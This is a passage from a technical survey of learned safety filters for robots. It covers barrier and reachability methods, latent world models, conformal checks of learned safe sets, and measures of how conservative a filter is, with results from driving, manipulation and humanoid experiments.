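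If a supervisor thinks the robot can brake at 2.5 m/s², they will put the edge of the safe set 0.8 m from the person when the robot is moving at 2 m/s. Staying inside this set takes half of the robot's real braking capacity, so the filter can enforce it. A supervisor who thinks the robot can brake at 10 m/s² will put the edge at 0.2 m. There the robot would have to brake twice as hard as it can, so the quadratic program has no solution. Even if the filter then brakes fully, the robot will hit the person at 1.4 m/s.

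In general, a robot can stay inside a perceived set computed by reachability if it can make every motion the person imagines it making. For example, a car that can turn at 1 radian per second can also drive as if it could turn at only 0.75. For the braking robot, McPherson and colleagues' rule against supervisors who overrate the robot therefore ensures that the filter can enforce the fitted set. Van Waveren and colleagues' rating-tuned barrier needs the same limit on its deceleration. A warning region drawn around stop signals has no such assurance, because it isn't based on the robot's dynamics.

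Adding a margin doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the supervisor who believes the robot can brake at 10 m/s² also wants a margin of 1 m, so that the boundary is d = 1 + v²/20. At 2 m/s, the boundary is 1.2 m from the person. A robot that starts to brake there stops 0.8 m away, so it avoids a collision but enters the 1 m margin.

### Combining the physical and the perceived set

In the last example, the robot cannot respect both boundaries by staying in the intersection of the two sets. At speeds below about 4.5 m/s, the perceived set lies entirely inside the physical one, so the intersection is just the perceived set, which the robot cannot stay in.

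The engineer should instead count leaving the perceived set as a failure and solve for V again with the real dynamics. The new margin function is the smaller of d and d − 1 − v²/20. Under full braking, the second of these shrinks until the robot stops, so the robot must be able to stop at least 1 m from the person. The new safe set is therefore d ≥ 1 + v²/10. At 2 m/s, the robot has to start braking at 1.4 m instead of 1.2 m.

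A robot may be unable to stay in the intersection of several safe sets even if it can stay in each one separately. For example, suppose a car can avoid a pillar only by turning left, but can give a person on its left the room they want only by turning right. No steering command satisfies both constraints. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) rules out such conflicts in its definition of a barrier for several constraints, which requires that in every permitted state, one available command satisfies all of them.

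*SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a sufficient condition called control sharing. If the same controller keeps the robot inside each set, it also keeps the robot inside their intersection. This applies to the supervisor who underrates the brakes, because full braking keeps the robot inside both the physical set and the supervisor's set. For less obvious cases, *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) provides an algorithm that engineers run once, before using the filter.

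If the check fails, solving for V with the smaller of the two margins gives the largest set that the robot can stay in without crossing either boundary. That set may be empty, for instance in a corridor too narrow for the space a person wants. The filter then has to allow less space than the person prefers, so it makes sense to treat the physical boundary as a hard constraint and only penalise crossing the perceived one.

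The same difficulty can arise with several physical obstacles, as in Bansal and Tomlin's chase with three vehicles. Derajić learns a barrier for one moving obstacle at a time and combines the results. The filter can then handle any number of obstacles, but this doesn't by itself ensure that the robot can avoid them all at once.

### Filters that need no model of the robot

The barrier condition contains dV/dt, which an engineer normally computes from the dynamics. For a racing car with sliding tyres, they may not have a usable formula. *Safety with Agency* avoids the need for one by learning a function Q(x, u), the worst margin the robot will meet if it takes action u now and then acts as safely as it can. V(x) is the highest Q over all actions. The filter picks the action closest to the one proposed, subject to

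Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of V that the robot must keep at each step. (The paper writes it as γ, the usual symbol for the discount factor.)

Suppose the braking robot chooses a command every 0.1 s and is again at 1 m and 2 m/s, where V is 0.6 m. Coasting for one step would lower V to 0.4 m, so Q for coasting is 0.4 m. With κ = 0.7, Q must be at least 0.42 m, so the robot has to brake at about 0.45 m/s².

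If Q is exact, the filter permits at least one action in every state in the safe set. The safest action has Q = V, which is at least κV when V ≥ 0. Any permitted action also has Q ≥ 0, so the next state is safe and the same argument applies there. A learned Q has errors, and when the team searched all actions for the permitted one closest to the driver's, the results were not safe enough. They now test 2,000 actions on the straight line between the driver's action and the safest one.

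*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the quadratic program but learns the quantities it needs from recorded transitions. One network learns V, and another learns how dV/dt depends on the control. For the braking robot, the second network would have to learn −v + uv/a, which is a straight line in u. The method assumes that the real dynamics are linear in the control, but it doesn't need a formula for them.

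In simulation, the learned V matched the exact solution for a simple system much like the braking robot. After training, Kim and Kim ran the filter a million times on each of four systems. On three of them, the quadratic program always had a solution. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose foot keeps striking the ground, it had no solution in 0.23% of cases, so the filter used the control that raised V fastest. They also showed that raising α from 0.5 to 5 makes an inverted pendulum accelerate faster and brake harder while staying within its limits.

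Kim and Kim then used the filter to protect policies that were still learning by trial and error. On Hopper and a double pendulum, the policies failed far less often during training and reached higher rewards sooner than with several other methods. One of those methods was a switching version of the same filter, and they conclude that switching does not suit such unstable systems. However, they tried only one switching threshold and did not test on a real robot.

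### Smooth corrections from yes-or-no labels

A switching filter mainly needs the sign of V, but a barrier filter also needs its slope. A V learned from yes-or-no image labels is nearly flat until just before the edge of the safe set.

Nakamura and colleagues prove an upper limit on how steep V can be. If ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, V changes by at most L times a factor that depends on the discount and the dynamics. The proof requires that small differences between states don't grow too quickly over time. Under this condition, a smooth ℓ is enough for a smooth V, but the proof doesn't rule out a smooth V when ℓ is steep.

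The paper makes two changes to the training. First, a penalty pushes the slope of ℓ toward a chosen value between safe and failed examples, without requiring new labels. Second, Q is trained in equal parts on actions from the safest policy and a task policy. Otherwise, Q would be trained mostly on cautious actions but then used to evaluate the less cautious ones that a nominal policy proposes.

On a simulated Dubins car, the penalty cut the largest single-step jump in ℓ by 86%. The paper also reports that barrier filtering made corrections 45% smaller than switching with the same V, averaging 1.1 instead of 2.0. Part of this difference arises because the penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. Without the penalty, corrections averaged 1.5 with switching and 1.3 with the barrier filter. Both barrier filters were as safe as their switching counterparts, keeping 97–100% of runs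 safe, compared with 41% without a filter.

The team then had a real arm pick up an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials for each filter from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

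With switching, the arm stalled instead of spilling, and it completed no more lifts than with the unfiltered policy. The smooth barrier filter steered the arm to a better grip. With this filter, the arm lifted the bag safely every time from the position where the nominal policy always spilled, but succeeded in only 40% of trials from the position where the policy's behaviour varied, because the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations the policy had not learned to handle. The 80% depends on this equal mix of starting positions.

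The filter compared up to 7,600 possible actions in about 10 milliseconds by looking up Q directly. Predicting each action's outcome with the world model took 115 milliseconds for 30 actions, and 50 actions exceeded the graphics processor's memory.

### How drivers experienced two filters

*Safety with Agency* tested whether people notice the difference between switching and gradual correction. In the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, 83 unpaid volunteers drove a BMW Z4 GT3 around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda to overtake. Leaving the track or touching the Mazda counted as failure. Training the filters' networks took 12.8 million simulated steps and more than three weeks.

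Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the barrier filter (29 people), a switching filter (29) or no filter (25), and finally for another five minutes without help. The team balanced the groups by driving experience, and participants knew only that they might receive AI assistance. Both filters measured danger with the same learned Q. Arrows on the screen showed each correction to the driver's steering and pedals.

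The table shows how the barrier filter compared with the alternatives in the second session.

| Measure | Against no filter | Against switching |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
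| Measured jerk | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Drivers with the barrier filter had almost no failures. There was no clear effect on collisions, perhaps partly because unassisted drivers who overtook too fast often slid off the track instead of hitting the Mazda. The networks were also not trained to account for an opponent that tries to cause a crash, because a filter that did so would never let anyone overtake.

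The barrier filter intervened 30.3% of the time, against 19.7% for the switching filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). Drivers with the switching filter felt less in control than in their first session. So the size of the corrections seems to matter more to drivers than how often they happen.

The team concludes that the barrier filter does not reduce people's sense of control or comfort compared with driving alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for its advantage over the switching filter. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for both control and comfort, and with 25 to 29 people per group, the study could have missed a modest loss. The comfort ratings also come from a simulator that doesn't move, so drivers didn't feel the jerks. Drivers rated the switching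 filter as less predictable than no filter, but that result is unreliable because answers to the two predictability questions were barely consistent with each other.

The study doesn't show which part of the design people liked. The team chose κ = 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. At 30 commands per second, this lets V fall by up to 30% in each step, which corresponds to an α of about 11. That is more permissive than either barrier in the braking example, so the filter intervened fairly late. Its advantage may come more from staying close to the driver's input than from braking early. In a separate test with an automated driver, a higher κ gave a smoother ride but changed the driver's input more.

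The barrier group was the only one to average a lap under three minutes in the second session, but the differences in lap time were not significant. In the last session, both groups that no longer had a filter became slower, while the unassisted group kept improving. This trend wasn't significant either, but it may mean people had begun to rely on the filter.

### A humanoid that walks around a bin

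In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) tested a switching filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter replaces the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning when their learned Q falls below a threshold. The robot's own controller does the walking, so the filter has to choose only these three numbers and doesn't control the joints.

Li compared filters that used a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), or both. In simulation, the robot crossed a room with up to two bins near its path. In the laboratory, it walked toward a goal with a bin directly in its way, once in each of ten layouts. Li then trained the filters further on 157 recordings of the real robot and repeated the ten layouts. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, then the share with a collision.

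| Sensors | Simulation | Real robot, before further training | Real robot, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% / 49% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 20% / 80% | 40% / 50% |
| LiDAR | 79% / 20% | 50% / 30% | 70% / 10% |
| Both | 79% / 18% | 60% / 20% | 80% / 10% |

A few of the simulation figures add up to slightly more than 100%, which they shouldn't under Li's definitions, so small differences between them mean little. Each filter had ten real runs, and the results for LiDAR alone and for both sensors differ by only one run. The camera's drop in performance from simulation to the real robot is much larger, and further training only partly reversed it. Adding a world model that predicted one step ahead made little difference on the real robot.

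The filters also let the robot get closer to obstacles than intended. Li defined failure as coming within 1 m of an obstacle, but with the best filter, the real robot's closest approach averaged 0.68 m, measured to the centre of the bin. The robot therefore often entered the failure set without touching anything. The extra distance worked as a buffer against collisions, but the filter would not have met a person's request to stay 1 m away.

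## Checking a learned safe set before and during use

Li's humanoid came closer to the bin than its filter was supposed to allow, but that result alone doesn't show which part of the filter failed. A learned filter can go wrong in four places, and a test that finds one fault can miss the others.

| What is wrong | How it shows | A test that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | The robot fails from states that the network labelled safe | Simulate the safest policy from many of those states |
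| Failure labels | The robot passes its tests, but people object to what it did | Have several people label the same images, some of them twice |
| Observations | A safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent | Measure how much the latent reveals about the safety label |
| Predicted dynamics | The next camera image doesn't match the prediction | Compare predicted and observed latents, and try actions that the recordings lack |

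### Counting failures from states labelled safe

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test a neural value function by simulation:

1. Draw N states at random from the learned safe set, which contains the states where V_θ is at least some threshold δ.
2. Simulate the learned safest policy from each state and record the worst margin.
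3. Count the failed runs, k.
4. Choose a small β and find the smallest ε for which

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The sum is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if a share ε of the set were unsafe. If this probability is tiny, the unsafe share is almost certainly smaller than ε. With no failures in N runs, the sum is (1 − ε)^N, so after 1,000 runs without a failure, we can be 99.9% confident that at most about 0.7% of the set is unsafe.

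The formula follows from either conformal prediction, which ranks the runs by their worst margin, or scenario optimisation, which finds a limit that holds in all but k of the sampled cases. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation here, so an engineer gains nothing by running both.

In a simulation with nine state variables, in which three cars try to avoid colliding with one another, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of that learned set is therefore safe. An earlier version of the test accepted a set only if the sample contained no failures. Tolerating some failures made it possible to verify a set about 45% larger, while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

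If too many runs fail, the engineer can raise δ or retrain the network on the margins recorded in simulation. When retraining, Lin and Bansal weight overestimates of safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no part of the original safe set passed at 99.99%, but after retraining, a set covering about 19% of the volume did.

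The bound limits the share of the learned safe set that is unsafe, but a robot doesn't visit all parts of the set equally often. In the braking example, the network puts the robot's stopping distance at 0.35 m instead of 0.4 m. If the test draws gaps evenly up to 10 m at a speed of 2 m/s, only about 0.5% of the learned safe set is unsafe. But with a nominal policy that keeps driving, every run enters that unsafe part and ends in a collision, because the filter doesn't brake until the gap is 0.35 m.

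One solution is to simulate the complete filter together with the task policy, as *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) does. In the simulation, a car meets a person crossing the road and isn't told whether they are on foot or on a Segway, or where they are going. The car updates the probability of each possibility as it observes the person, and the filter stops guarding against the unlikely ones. Of 20,000 runs, 438 failed, which gives a guarantee that at least 97.34% of runs are safe.

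In 338 of the failures, the person had done something the car had ruled out. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the car's inference would be correct. When the classifier predicts that it won't be, the car can hand control back to its driver. The remaining situations produced 107 failures in 20,000 runs, and the guaranteed share rose to 99.21%. Without the classifier, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a guaranteed share of only 98.7%.

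Both tests depend on the simulator and cover only runs of limited length. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. The person in Hu's simulation always followed the same adversarial policy, so someone who moves differently could cause more failures than the bound allows.

### When labellers disagree or change their minds

A simulated run counts as a failure only if the margin function ℓ classifies it as one. If ℓ was learned from images in which the labeller overlooked small spills, the robot can spill a little in every run and still pass. More runs will make the estimated failure rate more precise but won't reveal these spills.

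A fixed rule makes labels consistent. For the robot that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, Kim and colleagues labelled an image as a failure if the infrared camera showed an average above 72°C. In a second experiment, with rice, they counted more than five spilled grains as a spill. In the experiment with Skittles, they counted even one spilled sweet. Somebody still has to choose the rule, and the person who cleans up after the robot may want a different one.

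When people label images by eye, the first check is whether they agree. Several people should label the same images independently, with some images repeated later. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the images or the question is unclear. If each person is consistent but they differ from one another, they have different failure sets, and pooling their labels could produce a set that nobody wants. A high overall rate of agreement can hide these differences. For example, two people who each mark 5% of the images as spills, but never the same ones, still agree on 90% of the images.

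The engineer should then train ℓ and V separately on each person's labels and compare the safe sets, because some disagreements about failure don't change the safe set. Suppose one person labels a block as failed when it has tipped too far to recover, and another only when it lies on the table. Their failure sets differ, but both safe sets exclude a block that is bound to fall. If instead one person counts contact as failure and another counts any gap below 0.2 m, the safe set's boundary for the braking robot moves by 0.2 m at every speed.

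People who change their minds can relabel the old images. If the new failure set lies inside the old one, the old safe set is still safe, though more cautious than it needs to be. If the failure set has grown, bounds from simulated runs no longer apply, and the engineer has to recompute V and recount failures.

There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. Feldman and colleagues suggested checking one person's warning region against another person's stops, and Prabhakar and Billard suggested letting users revise their labels, but neither paper includes a test with people who disagreed or changed their minds.

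### Dangers that the robot cannot see

A latent filter computes V from the latent alone, so it classifies any two situations with the same latent the same way. Suppose the braking robot's latent contains the gap but not the speed. At a gap of 0.6 m, the true V is 0.6 m if the robot is standing still and −0.3 m if it is moving at 3 m/s. The filter must classify both states as safe, which is dangerous, or both as unsafe, which stops a robot that is in no danger.

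Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. With an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether it is failing now, as when it views hot wax through a colour camera. With a prediction gap, it can recognise a failure but can't predict it. In their example, a camera can show spilled rice but can't show beforehand whether an opaque bottle is empty or full of rice.

One way to find an estimation gap is to train a simple classifier to predict the safety label from the encoded image, then calculate how much of the uncertainty about the label it removes. For the wax, colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images removed 80%. Accuracy was much less informative, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because a classifier can score well just by labelling most images safe.

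For the rice, colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty, so this test revealed no problem. The prediction gap appeared only when the team compared the world model's forecasts with what happened next. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

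Both gaps have partial remedies. For the wax, the team trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour images, so that the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with three of 20 for the original colour-only filter. However, its latent still contained little information about the temperature, and it intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with a real infrared camera. In many trials, the original filter intervened early enough, but its safest policy then left the pan on the hotplate, so a test has to check both when a filter intervenes and what the robot does next.

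In the rice-pouring experiment, the team used conformal calibration to choose how high the predicted risk of a spill could be before the robot stopped pouring. They aimed to miss 12% of spills. The resulting threshold was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials with either model. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the model with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the colour-only model in 18%. Calibration made the colour-only model about as safe as the model with touch, but its threshold was so low that it also stopped most of the harmless pours.

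Engineers can also treat what the robot can't see as a disturbance. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports that robust optimisation in latent space improved safety even when the real dynamics were deterministic and all the uncertainty came from limited observations and world-model errors.

### How much margin a lossy encoder needs

An encoder is lossy if different physical states can produce the same latent. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out when a barrier function computed from such latents can still guarantee physical safety. Their answer is that the filter has to subtract two margins:

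E·L/α + D

The first margin covers errors in the predicted motion. E is the largest difference between the predicted and true rates of change of the latent, L is the steepest slope of the barrier function, and α sets how fast the barrier may fall. The second margin, D, covers information the encoder leaves out. It is the largest amount by which a state's true safety can fall below that of the state used to set the barrier's value, when both states share a latent.

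Suppose the braking robot's latent contains only the gap, and its speed never exceeds 2 m/s. States with the same gap then differ in V by up to 0.4 m, so D is 0.4 m when the standing robot is the reference. If the speed has no limit, D is infinite and no margin is enough.

D stays finite if the hidden quantity settles by itself. Mootz and colleagues prove that a guarantee can be impossible if the hidden quantity never affects the latent, grows by itself and can make the state worse without limit. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole on a track, the encoder kept the pole's angle and rotation speed but dropped the cart's position. Two runs produced identical latents, yet the carts left opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9 seconds. The latent model's predictions were accurate throughout, so no monitor that uses only the latents and commands could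 have raised an alarm.

For linear systems, an engineer can check for this before training a filter by testing whether safety depends on any hidden quantity that grows on its own. For learned encoders, Mootz and colleagues estimate the two margins from recorded runs. They trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and required one in each pair to also let a simple formula recover the cart's position.

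The extra requirement reduced the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends. The error in the predicted motion was slightly larger on average. After both margins were subtracted, 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement still had some region that could count as safe, while none of the 29 ordinary encoders in the comparison did.

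Those 29 ordinary encoders had also kept the cart on the track in every run, so the difference is only in what an engineer could hope to prove. The estimates come from samples and can be too low, so they are useful for choosing an encoder but not for certifying one. They also require records of the true physical state, which nobody has for a bag of sweets.

### Movements missing from the recordings

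A world model can also be wrong about things the camera shows clearly. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, the filter trained without right turns rejected states from which only a right turn could save the car. Lin and Bansal's test would not find this error, because it starts only from states labelled safe. To find it, the engineer has to start the car in rejected states and try other controls. If any of them keeps the car safe, the label was wrong. The filter's own safest policy may not find such controls, because it learned to drive in a world model without right turns.

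Recordings without failures can instead lead a filter to classify unsafe actions as safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered one of the two forbidden areas. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions would treat the drive as safe.

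Their filter treats unfamiliar predictions as failures:

1. Train several networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent from the current one and an action.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree, leaving out randomness that all the networks predict. Strong disagreement suggests that the recordings contain little like this movement.
3. Set a threshold by conformal calibration on recordings that played no part in the training, so that familiar movements rarely exceed it.
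4. Add every prediction above the threshold to the failure set and solve for V again.

The last step makes the robot start turning back while it still can, instead of only raising an alarm when it is too late.

In one test, the forbidden region did not appear in any of 1,000 recorded drives, yet the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the team raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

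A simulated robot arm then pulled the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The top block had to end up on the bottom one.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
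| With a measure that also counts randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The second step leaves out randomness because counting it prevented a few more failures but left far more attempts unfinished, as the bottom row shows. Seo and colleagues also tested the uncertainty check on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, it collapsed less often with the check than without it.

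The calibration limits how often the filter rejects familiar movements, but not how many unfamiliar ones it accepts, because the team had no labelled examples of unfamiliar movements.

### Recalibrating while the robot moves

A threshold set in advance can become wrong when the floor gets wet or the load changes. Huriot and colleagues adjust theirs at every step, using adaptive conformal inference. Before each action, the filter predicts a value Q for how safe the action is. After the action, it uses the new camera image to calculate what Q should have been and records any overestimate. It ranks the past overestimates and uses the ranking to set an allowance. If the Q of the next task action doesn't exceed the usual threshold by at least that allowance, the safest policy takes over.

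A miss is a step where the overestimate was larger than the allowance. If ε is the share of misses that the engineer tolerates, the filter uses a working level ε_t, which it updates after each step:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + λ(ε − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower ε_t means a larger allowance. In the experiments, ε was 0.2 for the Dubins car and λ was 0.05, so each miss lowered the level by 0.04 and every other step raised it by 0.01. The level can stay within its range only if there are about four other steps for every miss, which is how the method keeps the share of misses near 20%.

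This works for any sequence of errors, even if conditions keep changing, but only in the long run. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from ε by at most

(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + λ) / (λT)

If the level starts at 0.2, the bound is 17/T. Over 600 steps, the share is therefore within about 3 percentage points of the target, but over 17 steps the bound guarantees nothing. The misses can also come close together. After a long stretch without any, the level can rise to about 1, and it could then take some 25 misses in a row before the filter is certain to hand over to the safest policy. A robot next to a wall could crash during such a run even if its average over the whole day is good.

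The guarantee also refers to the learned V. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee and don't claim that the safest policy is safe. They compared their filter with a fixed-threshold filter by counting the steps at which the learned V was too low. For a Dubins car with randomly varying steering, their filter reduced the count from 4.8 to 1.7 in runs of about 600 steps. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps, it reduced the count from 140 to 36, and the car reached about as many goals (1.20 against 1.16). Without a filter, the car reached 5.92 goals. These step counts are based on the learned V, so they don't show how often the cars hit something.

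### Measuring the world model's error directly

If V comes from a faulty world model, the prediction and the later correction can contain the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated Dubins car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone that was absent from training. The car crashed with both Huriot and colleagues' filter and Seo and colleagues' filter. Huriot and colleagues' measure of overestimation stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The networks in Seo and colleagues' filter kept making similar predictions because they had all learned the same normal speed.

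Cao and Bansal compare the world model's prediction with the next image instead:

1. Encode the new camera image and measure the distance between its latent and the one that the world model predicted.
2. Add this error to a list and use adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius that should cover the next error. A limit calibrated on earlier runs keeps the radius from growing too large.
3. Predict the latent that the nominal action would lead to.
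4. Search within the radius around that prediction for the latent with the lowest V.
5. Let the nominal action through only if this lowest V is above the threshold.

While the predictions are good, the radius stays small and the filter acts much like an ordinary one. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the lowest V fell, and the car turned away in time. The filter starts each run with the largest radius because it has no errors to learn from yet.

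A real robot arm then had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under familiar conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the new filter and the one by Seo and colleagues still prevented many. When the world model received outdated images, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter's search took about 40 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough for this arm, while the other filters took 17–18.

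In a simulation where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures when the team disturbed the world model's timing or images. But it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. The new filter completed the most attempts under those conditions.

The theorem behind the method limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is weak with the settings for the real arm. For a ten-second run, the upper bound is about 56% of the steps, with 75% confidence. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter changes what the robot does. Cao and Bansal do not formally claim that the robot will be safe.

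This filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it helps less if the floor first becomes slippery just in front of the obstacle. It also misses whatever the encoder leaves out. With the encoder that dropped the cart's position, the predicted and observed latents would match all the way to the end of the track.

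## Measuring and reducing the performance lost to safety

In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled. Anyone who counted only failures would have ranked it first, although the robot frequently left its job undone. To see what a filter costs and what it buys, engineers need at least four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
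|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | The share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts (its miss rate) | The average can hide one kind of hazard that the filter often misses |
| Needless refusals | The share of safe actions that the filter refuses | A filter can lower it by accepting more of everything |
| Task completion | The share of runs in which the robot finishes its task | Some papers include runs with a failure on the way |
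| Time lost | The extra time compared with the same robot and policy without a filter | Runs that end early in a crash look fast |

Researchers also count how often a filter overrides the policy, but this count is a poor measure of what bothers people. In the racing study, drivers were more satisfied with the filter that intervened more often but made smaller corrections.

### Comparing filters at the same miss rate

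A learned filter gives each action a danger score and refuses the action if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces needless refusals but lets more hazards through. A filter that accepts everything has no needless refusals, so the rate of needless refusals means little without the miss rate at the same threshold.

In an experiment by Mootz and colleagues, two filters were compared with thresholds that allowed each to miss 2% of hazards. The first refused 30.2% of safe actions and the second refused 16.1%. The first filter's rate fell to 10.5%, below the second's, when its threshold allowed it to miss 10% of hazards.

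Conformal calibration can set every filter's threshold for the same miss rate, so that their performance can be compared. Comparing filters at several miss rates is also useful, because a small change in a threshold can reduce performance a lot. In the block-lifting test, halving SQRL's risk threshold raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%.

### What makes a filter refuse safe actions

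*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if that action would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. It proves that a policy trained and used with this filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available during training. It also makes every other policy safe, so no policy can earn more reward by being unsafe.

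A reckless policy might still be faster than the best safe one, but the theorem implies that any further loss in performance comes from an imperfect filter or from a policy that hasn't learned to work with its filter. The theorem doesn't cover a filter added to a policy that was trained without it, as with the policy that stalled over the open bag of sweets.

One reason a filter can be too restrictive is that it guards against the worst case. At 2 m/s, allowing for worn brakes or for a person who steps forward raises the braking robot's gap from 0.4 m to 0.5 or 0.6 m, although the brakes may be good and most people don't walk into a moving robot.

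Engineers also add margins to allow for errors in a learned V, or because people want more room. In McPherson and colleagues' experiment, wider margins of the second kind reduced needless interventions, a benefit that the physical safe set doesn't show.

Another cause is information missing from the robot's representation. If a latent omits the robot's speed, for instance, a cautious filter has to treat a stationary robot as if it were moving.

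Finally, some filters search for an escape among random control sequences and intervene if they find none. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) limits the resulting loss by testing at least

N = (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

sequences. If none of them is safe, then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the sequences that the filter could have drawn are safe. For ε = 5% and β = 0.1%, it has to test 317. A rare escape may still exist, so the method also tries to sample several different kinds of manoeuvre.

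### Counting the refusals that a latent forces

Dropped information is hard to notice because the filter can still meet its target for missed hazards. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues measure the problem using recorded actions, each labelled safe or unsafe by its outcome. Two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent, so they group recordings with similar latents and similar actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

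Suppose the recordings fall into four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 14 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain both safe and hazardous actions, and they hold 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse B, C and D to avoid all misses, so it also refuses those 40 safe actions. If it refuses only these cells, its rate of needless refusals is 40%, the minimum. By the same argument, the overlap is always the lowest possible rate of needless refusals for such a filter if it accepts none of the recorded hazards.

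A single recording can change the bound substantially. If the filter accepted the one hazard in cell B, its refusals would drop from 40% to 15%, with a miss rate of 4%. Overlap also depends on the number of cells, since larger cells are more likely to contain both kinds of action. The bound is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it doesn't limit a trained classifier, which can treat actions within the same cell differently.

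### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. Each episode has a block in a random place. The block appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. An action is five pushes, and it is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

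The team compared three existing designs. In the first, a classifier uses the latent of a world model trained without safety labels. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the labels. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone and passes only 20 numbers to the filter, while the planner keeps the original world model. The team also tested a filter that received the exact state, including the block's position. Every filter had a target miss rate of 2% of hazards.

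| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
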